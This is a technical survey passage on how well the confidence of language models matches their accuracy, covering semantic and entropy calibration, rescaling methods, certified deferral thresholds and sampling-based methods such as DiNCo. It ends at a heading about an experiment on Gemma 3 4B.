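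Formally, let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ with the text $z$, and let $B(z)$ be the meaning of that text. The probability of meaning $k$ and the confidence are

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x), \qquad c = \max_k \pi(k).$$

The model is calibrated over meanings if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common meaning is right 70% of the time. Answer agreement, as defined earlier, is slightly different because it measures support for one particular answer, even if most samples contradict it.

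With few samples, the largest group's share overstates the model's confidence. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group averages 62% of the samples when there are ten and 56% when there are fifty. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another.

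### Why training on text should produce it

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this kind of calibration through log loss, the penalty used to train base models. Suppose a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of every text that expresses that answer by 0.643, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, would lower the confidence to 60%. Log loss would rise by 0.154 on the questions where the answer is right and fall by 0.288 on the others, an average decrease of 0.023.

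They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument for a single probability threshold, but this proof covers every level of confidence.

A model writes one token at a time, so it would have to make the adjustment token by token. If $s$ is the factor applied to the most common meaning (0.643 in the example), the new probability of the next token is

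$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (s-1)\,g_i\bigr],$$

where $g_i$ is the chance that the finished answer will have that meaning if $z_i$ comes next. In the example, the model should make "Paris" less likely as a first word and "Rome" more likely. It should leave "The" alone if 70% of the answers that start with "The" go on to name Paris.

The adjustment is therefore easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely each meaning is. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if these estimates were available. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This leads to three predictions:

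- Base models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly.
- Reinforcement learning and preference training can break this calibration, because they don't use log loss.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

The assumption about training has some support at the level of single tokens. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated the next-token probabilities of 45 models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. This lowered log loss by less than 0.34%, so the probabilities were already close to calibrated on ordinary text. But calibration errors can have little effect on log loss. The 10-point error in the example adds only 0.023 to the loss on the token that decides the answer, which would hardly show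 in an average over a long passage.

A calibrated model can still be very inaccurate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between separately trained models reveals some of what they are missing, but it reveals less in small models, where more of the error is shared.

### What 650 tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two maths datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for maths, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

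Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. A base model's accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale, did not correlate with its calibration error. However, Qwen2.5-0.5B was poorly calibrated when it answered maths problems in full sentences. It was also poor at predicting its own answers in that setting, as the theory would suggest.

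The researchers tested that link directly by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. Calibration error was low when this distribution was easy to predict and high when it was hard to predict, which was mainly when the models reasoned step by step.

Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. In the cleanest comparison, which used three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This fits the theory, since DPO was the only stage that did not use log loss.

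Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on maths. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples had a different answer. With step-by-step reasoning, instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions that appear in that text. Good calibration over meanings doesn't guarantee good discrimination, which is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

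### Instruction-tuned models with longer answers

Sampled answers may stay better calibrated after instruction tuning than those results suggest. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on science and maths questions. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated in both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, while stated confidence and P(True) had little relation to accuracy.

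This conflicts with the third prediction less than it seems to. Müller and colleagues summarise calibration mainly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if confidence is 20 points too high or too low in every bin. The underconfident reasoning that Nakkiran and colleagues found could therefore still score well on this measure. Müller and colleagues also used a different method, in which models judged each option of a multiple-choice question separately. Their smallest models had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to smaller ones.

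Müller and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to each answer letter. Many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter, although Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated it on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it out and were often at least as well calibrated as their base models. The pattern varied by developer rather than by model size. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, but the developers' training details are not public.

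Instruction tuning can improve the calibration of token probabilities on some tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models at sorting user requests by purpose, using the probability of the written label as the confidence. Calibration was worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085, and Qwen2.5-7B's roughly halved. These improvements may occur because tuned models are more likely to write only the requested label, while base models spread their probability over other continuations.

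### Uncertainty over whole texts

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured calibration in long passages, where there may be no right answer. They compared two averages:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim \hat{p}}\bigl[-\ln \hat{p}(\hat{Y})\bigr], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\ln \hat{p}(Y)\bigr].$$

$H$ is the model's entropy, its average uncertainty over text $\hat{Y}$ that it generates, and $L$ is its log loss on human text $Y$. The calibration error is the difference between $H$ and $L$, divided by the number of tokens. If entropy is higher than log loss, the model is underconfident and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the model is overconfident and its text tends to become repetitive.

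Researchers had base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families continue the start of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program for up to 1,024 tokens. The models were underconfident, and more so as the text grew longer. This can happen even if next-token probabilities are calibrated on human text, because a model that continues its own text also builds on its own mistakes.

The error followed a power law in model size $N$, proportional to $N^b$, so a tenfold increase in size multiplies it by $10^b$:

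| Text | Model families | Exponent $b$ | Error after a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and stories | Llama 2, Pythia | about 0.0 | unchanged |
| Wikipedia and stories | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | 74% of the original |
| Code | Llama 2, Pythia | about −0.2 | 63% of the original |
| Code | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about −0.35 | 45% of the original |

At the newer families' rates, increasing a model's size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters would cut the error by about 35% for ordinary text and 69% for code. Cutting the error to a tenth of its original value would take a model about 50 million times larger for ordinary text and 700 times larger for code.

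Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a token seen only once in training can make the rest of the text go wrong. Ordinary text has so many rare words that more training data keeps adding new ones, while code has fewer. The predicted exponents were 0.09 for Wikipedia, −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for code, fairly close to the measured ones. This match is suggestive but not conclusive, because it covers only three kinds of text.

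Instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised log loss, and the largest models ended up overconfident. Larger models changed more in the Qwen2.5 family, but not reliably in other families.

### Why accuracy confuses comparisons of size

As with stated confidence, a larger model can have a lower ECE simply because it gets more questions right. A model that is overconfident at every confidence level can't have an ECE above its error rate, so the maximum is 0.60 at 40% accuracy and 0.10 at 90%. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error, apart from this limit, in the overconfident settings they tested.

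Low accuracy can also make small models' probability estimates look better than they are. Kadavath and colleagues found that Brier scores on a programming test did not improve with size, because the smallest models' programs were almost always wrong. A model can get a good Brier score there by giving every program a low probability of being right.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy by comparing models on questions where they all did equally well. They used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). They kept the 1,436 science, maths and health questions from MMLU-Pro on which all three models agreed. Each model was right on 780 of these (54.3%). The Brier score got worse with model size, by a large amount from 8 to 12 billion parameters and a smaller amount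 from 12 to 14 billion.

The ranking of the models depended on which questions were used, and it reversed on the full test. There, with confidence measured after the answer, the Brier score improved from 0.423 for Llama to 0.387 for Gemma and 0.265 for Phi-4.

Hager and colleagues warn that their filter probably keeps only questions that are either easy enough for every model or too hard for all of them. The filter also affects each model differently, raising Llama's accuracy from 36.6% on the full test to 54.3% but lowering Phi-4's, which is 68.0% on the full test. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on the full test could look miscalibrated on the filtered one. The models also come from three developers, so they differ in more than size.

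The confidence scores came from probes rather than from the models' own token probabilities or stated percentages. The probes were trained on easy questions, which the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Such training data contains few mistakes, so a probe learns to predict success on almost every question. Adding ECE to accuracy on the full test gives an upper bound on the probes' mean confidence of about 82% for Llama, 93% for Gemma and 94% for Phi-4. At equal accuracy, differences like these could produce the reported trend even if the larger models lost no information.

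### Training a probe on artificial mistakes

Hager and colleagues designed the probes to test a remedy for the shortage of hard training questions. They made a copy of each model worse at easy questions, trained a probe on the copy's activations, and then used the probe on the original model, whose answers did not change. They weakened the copies using either dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on chosen examples.

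They tested the probes on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, reading the activations either before or after the answer. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 combinations of model, test and position, and unlearning improved it in 10. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, dropout with the probe after the answer cut ECE from 0.455 to 0.100 and the Brier score from 0.423 to 0.219. But AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.708, as it did in half of the 12 dropout results. Most of the benefit came from lower confidence rather than better detection of mistakes.

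On GPQA, no probe had a better Brier score than a constant prediction equal to the model's accuracy. Finding that constant would require graded hard questions, though, and this method is meant to work without them. The improved probes' Brier scores stayed fairly stable across the three models on the filtered questions, which suggests that the apparent harm from model size came largely from how the original probes were trained.

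### What size changes for each signal

The evidence differs by signal and by the kind of model:

| Signal | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer letter | Often well calibrated; improved with size in Anthropic's 2022 models, but with no consistent trend in newer families | Often close to 100% on one letter; larger models can have lower ECE because they are more accurate |
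| Most common meaning among samples | Usually well calibrated for direct answers, with no clear effect of size | Mixed results, with no clear benefit from size beyond higher accuracy |
| Entropy of long texts | Too high; falls slowly with size for ordinary text and faster for code | Lower than in base models, and too low in some of the largest |
| Stated confidence | Poorly calibrated on MMLU; little evidence about size | High at every size, so ECE falls mainly as accuracy rises |

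A base model of a few billion parameters can be about as well calibrated as a much larger one when it answers directly. Using that calibration requires sampling many answers to each question, and the instruction-tuned version of the same model may not be as well calibrated.

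## Rescaling confidence and deciding when a model should defer

A small model's inflated confidence is easy to lower. A developer marks a few hundred of the model's answers as right or wrong, fits a formula that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence, and applies it to every later answer. The relabelling of the ten answers in the first section was a correction of this kind. The developer can then add deferral, which means sending a question to a person or a stronger model whenever the corrected confidence falls below a set threshold.

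### Three correction methods

Two of the methods work with log-odds. The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logit is 0 at 50% confidence, 2.20 at 90% and −2.20 at 10%.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive constant $T$:

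$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it away. Temperature scaling became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to image classifiers. It cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for one network that sorted pictures into 100 categories.

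Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a constant $a$ and adds another constant $b$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise log loss on the marked answers. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is zero, so $\sum_i \hat{c}_i = \sum_i y_i$. Mean corrected confidence therefore equals accuracy on these answers, which removes the overconfidence gap on them.

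Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. It finds the function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(g(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

while never decreasing as confidence rises. In practice, each confidence level gets the accuracy of its answers, and neighbouring levels share an average if the higher one was less accurate. In the ten-answer example, the answers at 35% and 85% were both right half the time, so isotonic regression would change both values to 50%, and 95% to 75%. ECE on those ten answers would then be zero, but a system that could previously answer four, eight or all ten of the questions could now only answer four or all ten.

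These methods also work on token confidence. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to the average raw token score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU. ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.090 on questions they had not used for fitting.

### Confidence of 90% and accuracy of 22.4%

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 22.4% of the time. Temperature scaling divides the logit of 0.9, which is 2.197, by the temperature. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 75%, a temperature of 10 to 55.5% and a temperature of 100 to 50.5%. The confidence stays above 50% at any positive temperature because the divided logit is still positive, and a positive logit corresponds to a probability above 50%.

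Platt scaling can lower confidence further. The logit of 0.224 is −1.243, so with $a = 1$, setting $b = -1.243 - 2.197 = -3.44$ gives a corrected confidence of 22.4%.

Shen turns this into a general result. Suppose every raw confidence is above one half and accuracy is below one half. Every logit is then positive and stays positive after division by $T$, so every corrected confidence, and therefore their mean, is above one half. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so

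$$\text{ECE} > \frac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}.$$

At 22.4% accuracy, the lower limit is 0.276. This was the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the best temperature was at the top of the range that Shen searched, which ended at 100:

| Model and benchmark | Lower limit | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling |
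|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B on ARC | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA | 0.276 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Llama3.2-1B on ARC | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.070 |
| Llama3.2-1B on TruthfulQA | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.073 |
| Llama3.2-3B on TruthfulQA | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| Gemma3-1B on ARC | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Gemma3-1B on TruthfulQA | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.088 |

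By the paper's own figures, five of the eight are within one percentage point of the limit and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it, although the paper describes all eight as within one point. None is below the limit, as the proof requires.

Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations, but raised it from 0.023 to 0.033 for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, where the model was already well calibrated. Its ECE was lower than temperature scaling's in 15 combinations, higher in six and the same in one, and its advantage was large mainly where the model was usually wrong. These results are inconsistent with Shen's statement that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case and always beat temperature scaling.

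The limit of one half applies only when the correction starts from a single number. Guo and colleagues instead divide the raw scores of all $K$ options by $T$ before converting them into probabilities. As $T$ grows, the top probability falls towards $1/K$, which is 1% for 100 image categories and 25% for a question with four options. A developer who can read the scores of the answer letters can therefore use temperature scaling to lower confidence much further than one who has only the stated percentage.

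### Why a better ECE may not help to find errors

A strictly increasing correction $g$ leaves the possible groups of accepted answers unchanged, as Shen's result in the first section states, because $g(c_i) \ge \tau$ exactly when $c_i \ge g^{-1}(\tau)$. Coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate on those questions) depend only on which answers the system accepts, so such a correction can't improve the trade-off between them. It also can't change AUROC.

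Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is too when its slope $a$ is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's fits. Isotonic regression can give several raw values the same corrected value, so it isn't always strictly increasing. It reduced 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3 on average, and to one in the worst cases, where confidence can no longer be used to accept some answers and defer others.

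A low ECE doesn't show that a model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On ARC, Platt scaling cut Gemma3-1B's ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC stayed at 0.516, close to chance. A developer could have got a similar ECE by ignoring the model's confidence and reporting 25% for every answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing which answers to accept.

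Corrected confidence is still useful for setting a threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, referring a question costs $R$, and the person who receives it always answers correctly. Answering costs $(1-p)L$ on average when the chance of being right is $p$, so the system should defer when

$$p < 1 - \frac{R}{L}.$$

If a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral, a model should defer when its confidence is below 90%. This rule works only if the model's confidence matches the probability that its answer is correct. Without rescaling, a model that states 95% confidence in every answer would never defer, however often it was wrong.

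### Certifying an error rate

A threshold can look safe on a small sample by chance. The standard Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for this by giving an upper limit on the true error rate. The calculation is simplest when a model makes no errors. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of getting $n$ answers in a row right would be $0.9^n$, which is 5.2% for 28 answers and 4.7% for 29. A developer who wants to certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence therefore needs at least 29 accepted answers, even if all of them are right.

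With $k$ errors among $n$ accepted answers, the upper limit is the error rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j} r^j (1-r)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a misleading result, 5% in this example. A single error raises the number of answers needed from 29 to 46.

A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one is more likely to be misled by chance. With twenty thresholds, each with a 5% risk of a misleading limit, the combined risk could be far above 5%. Shen divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, so each of the twenty has a risk of 0.25% and the total can't exceed 5%. A threshold then needs 57 answers with no errors, since 57 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n \le 0.0025$.

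The same marked answers can be used to fit Platt scaling and to choose the threshold. The raw confidences alone determine which groups of answers a threshold could accept, and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ doesn't change those groups. Platt scaling therefore adds nothing to the certificate, since a threshold on raw confidence would accept the same answers. The argument for reusing the answers fails for isotonic regression, which uses the marks to decide which confidence levels to merge.

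### Three certified combinations out of 22

Shen used 200 marked answers for each combination of model and benchmark. At a maximum error rate of 20%, three combinations received a certificate:

| Model and benchmark | Questions answered | Error rate among them | Error rate without deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
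| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

At a maximum error rate of 10%, none did, and much of the reason is the small sample. With 200 marked answers and twenty thresholds, a model that answers everything can make at most eight errors and still be certified at 10%, an accuracy of 96%. The most accurate model in the study was right 91.8% of the time. Its true error rate was probably below 10%, but proving that without deferring any questions would take roughly 2,000 marked answers.

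In the two ARC combinations, the model answers nearly every question, so the certificate is mostly evidence that the model is accurate. Confidence had a large effect only on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-14B deferred 56 of every 100 questions. About 41 of those 56 answers were right, so a person checking them would spend most of the time on questions the model had already answered correctly.

Perfect discrimination, with every right answer ranked above every wrong one, would allow much higher coverage. A system could accept all the right answers and then add wrong ones until they made up the permitted share $r$ of accepted answers. Its coverage would be $p/(1-r)$, capped at 1, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, this would raise Qwen2.5-14B's coverage from 43.6% to 98%. Llama3.1-8B, which received no certificate on that benchmark, could have answered 63% of the questions.

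The system correctly deferred the domestic violence question from the first section. Qwen2.5-14B stated 90% confidence in its wrong answer, but Platt scaling lowered that confidence to 69.6%, below the certified threshold of 70.2%. An answer with a raw confidence of 100% dropped to 94% and passed. The threshold is the lowest confidence the system accepts, so the accepted answers as a group were right more often than that, 85.8% of the time.

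### Thresholds carried from one benchmark to another

A developer may want to choose a threshold on one set of questions and use it on another. Shen tested this with five models by taking thresholds chosen on ARC for a maximum error rate of 20% and applying them to TruthfulQA:

| Model | Answered, raw confidence | Error rate | Answered, after temperature scaling | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
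| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none answered |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Every model exceeded 20% with raw confidence. Four of the five answered nearly every question, because they were about as confident on the harder benchmark as on the easier one. Fitting a separate temperature for each benchmark helped only Gemma3-12B, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA better than most models' did. That fit also needs marked answers from TruthfulQA, which a developer could use to choose a new threshold directly.

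A temperature fitted to one model and benchmark transfers to others no better than a threshold does. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated confidence of 90% should become about 91% on ARC and 56% on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 model-benchmark combinations where the best temperature fell below the search limit, mean ECE was 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with one temperature per benchmark, and 0.072 with one per combination.

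In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 14 datasets and found that thresholds chosen on 13 of them worked well on the one left out. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shen's result, because their thresholds fix the share of questions that the system defers, while Shen's limit the error rate. Chuang and colleagues explain their finding by the distribution of confidence, which depended on the model and the type of signal but hardly at all on the dataset. A threshold that defers 30% of questions on one dataset will therefore defer about 30% on another. If the second dataset is harder, the system still accepts about 70% of the answers, and more of them are wrong.

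### Passing questions to a larger model

Deferring to a larger model needs no human time, but the larger model has to be better on the questions it receives. If the small model's accuracy is $S$ and the larger model's is $B$, deferring a random share $d$ of the questions gives an accuracy of $S + d(B-S)$. A confidence signal is useful only if it gives higher accuracy than this when the same share is deferred. In the tests by Chuang and colleagues, stated confidence was consistently a poor signal for deciding when to defer. The best signals were trained probes and perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

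In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested deferral to a larger model using small models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters. The uncertainty in the small models' token probabilities was almost zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset, whether the answer was right or wrong, so it could not guide deferral. Mudgal then sampled five answers and deferred when they disagreed. For SmolLM2-360M, this raised accuracy by 26 points on average when the larger model was Phi-3.5-mini, but by only 3 points when it was SmolLM2-1.7B. Gemma3-1B repeated the same wrong answers, so its uncertainty did not indicate its errors, and accuracy fell by 3 points.

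The size of these gains is doubtful. Mudgal used 20 to 50 questions per dataset and chose each threshold from 15. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B scored between 0% and 8% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the scorer probably failed to parse many of their replies. Some of their improvement from deferral may come from a larger model following the answer format.

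Deferral worked better in a test of small commercial models, whose weights are not public. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) had them judge 2,100 times whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.857. When its less confident judgements were passed to Claude Opus 4.6, kappa (chance-corrected agreement with human markers) was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for Haiku alone and 0.819 for Opus alone. This cost 76% less than using Opus for every judgement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, and no confidence threshold for deferral brought its results close to those of the larger Gemini model.

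The share of questions a small model defers can understate how much computation the stronger model still does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a system in which Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning that rewarded calibrated confidence, passed maths problems to the stronger Qwen3.7-Flash. A Clopper–Pearson bound limited how often the small model answered wrongly when the stronger one would have been right. With a limit of 1%, the system deferred 65% of the problems but saved only 10% of the stronger model's tokens, presumably because the deferred problems needed longer solutions. Accuracy was 83.0%, slightly above the 82.6% from sending every problem to the stronger model, which sometimes fails where the small one succeeds.

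Deferring a question that the small model will probably get wrong helps only if the larger model is more likely to get it right. Hao and colleagues therefore calibrate both models and group questions by the small model's confidence. They compare the two models' average calibrated confidence in each group and use the larger model only where its advantage is big enough. This requires running both models on the marked questions, but afterwards the small model's confidence is enough to decide whether to defer.

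### When future questions differ from the sample

A certificate holds only if future questions are, in effect, random draws from the same source as the marked ones. A change in the mix of questions can invalidate it even if the model does as well as before on each type. Suppose a system's accepted answers are wrong 5% of the time on easy questions and 25% on hard ones. If three-quarters of the accepted answers are to easy questions, the overall error rate is 10%. If that share falls to half, the error rate rises to 15%.

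*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested token-confidence thresholds on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. When the mix of question groups changed, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. The paper's remedy is to certify a separate threshold for each group. On ARC, this removed the violations for Qwen and Llama, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The method divides $\delta$ among the groups but not among the 100 candidate thresholds in each, as Shen's proof would require, so its formal guarantee is less well supported than its results on ARC.

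A certificate can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied prediction sets, which are lists of options meant to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. They tested eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, with a target of 90%. When the settings were the same in calibration and use, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the temperature or compression level differed, that share fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

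The largest failures occurred at low temperatures, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, so a right answer that isn't its first choice easily falls below a cut-off chosen at a higher temperature. Temperature doesn't affect a percentage that the model writes out as directly, but compression could still change it. Shen's certificates come from compressed versions of the models, so a developer who installs a different version would need to mark a new sample.

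## Better confidence through repeated sampling or further training

Rescaling does not improve the ranking of a model's answers by confidence, so a developer who wants a better ranking needs more information about each answer. Running the model several times per question or training it further can provide that information.

### What repeated sampling can detect

Answer agreement estimates how likely the model is to give a particular answer. If that probability is 0.7, ten samples estimate it with a standard error of 0.14 and a hundred with 0.05. Extra samples make the estimate more precise, but they only measure how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will show about 95% agreement however often it is sampled.

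Repeated mistakes also limit discrimination. If a share $u$ of the wrong answers gets full agreement, those answers can at best tie with the right ones, so AUROC can't exceed $1 - u/2$. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, one model made nine errors and repeated four of them in every extra sample. Its AUROC could therefore be at most 0.78, and the measured value was 0.765. The other model repeated two of its eight errors this way, which gave a cap of 0.875 and a measured value of 0.790. Combining agreement with stated confidence brought no statistically reliable benefit.

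Small models also repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3-8B. Among the questions the model never got right, they distinguish "stably wrong" cases, where the samples converge on one false answer, from cases where the wrong answers are scattered. Checking whether samples agree exposes only the scattered errors.

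### Rating the alternatives as well

A model may express high confidence in an answer simply because the prompt contains it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model that has no information about a Korean actor might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the total of 120% shows that the model is guessing.

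Their method, DiNCo, has the model generate alternatives $d_1, \ldots, d_K$ to its answer $a$ and rate each one in its own prompt. If $f$ is the confidence the model gives, the corrected value is

$$c = \frac{f(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\ f(a) + \sum_{k} w_k f(d_k)\bigr)}.$$

A separate small language model sets the weight $w_k$, which is small when an alternative repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. With weights of 1, a model that gives 90% to its own answer and 80% and 70% to two alternatives ends up at 0.9 / 2.4, or 37.5%. If it gives both alternatives 0%, its confidence stays at 90%. DiNCo then averages this confidence with the agreement among sampled answers.

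Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DiNCo on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using P(True) as the initial confidence. The agreement method used ten samples, and DiNCo used five samples and five alternative answers.

| Model | ECE, P(True) | ECE, agreement | ECE, DiNCo | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
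| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |

DiNCo took 32% more computation than ten samples. For Qwen3-8B, a hundred samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DiNCo, and agreement among them still performed worse. The alternatives add information because the answer a model rates highest is often not the one it is most likely to produce. Qwen3-8B gave its most probable answer the highest rating on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

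DiNCo's correction works best when the model is guessing. If the model has learned something false, it gives low confidence to the alternatives, including the true one, and its confidence in the false answer stays high. The benefit also varies with the task and the model. On individual claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, DiNCo's AUROC was about the same as that of agreement. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.75 for DiNCo on three of four small models. DiNCo failed on the fourth, Gemma 2 2B, with an AUROC of 0.566 and an ECE of 0.408, worse than the ECE of 0.256 for the model's stated confidence. Accuracy was also 11 to 19 points lower than with ordinary decoding, because DiNCo's default settings use a different search to choose the answer. Keeping the model's ordinary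 answer should avoid most of that loss.

### Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B

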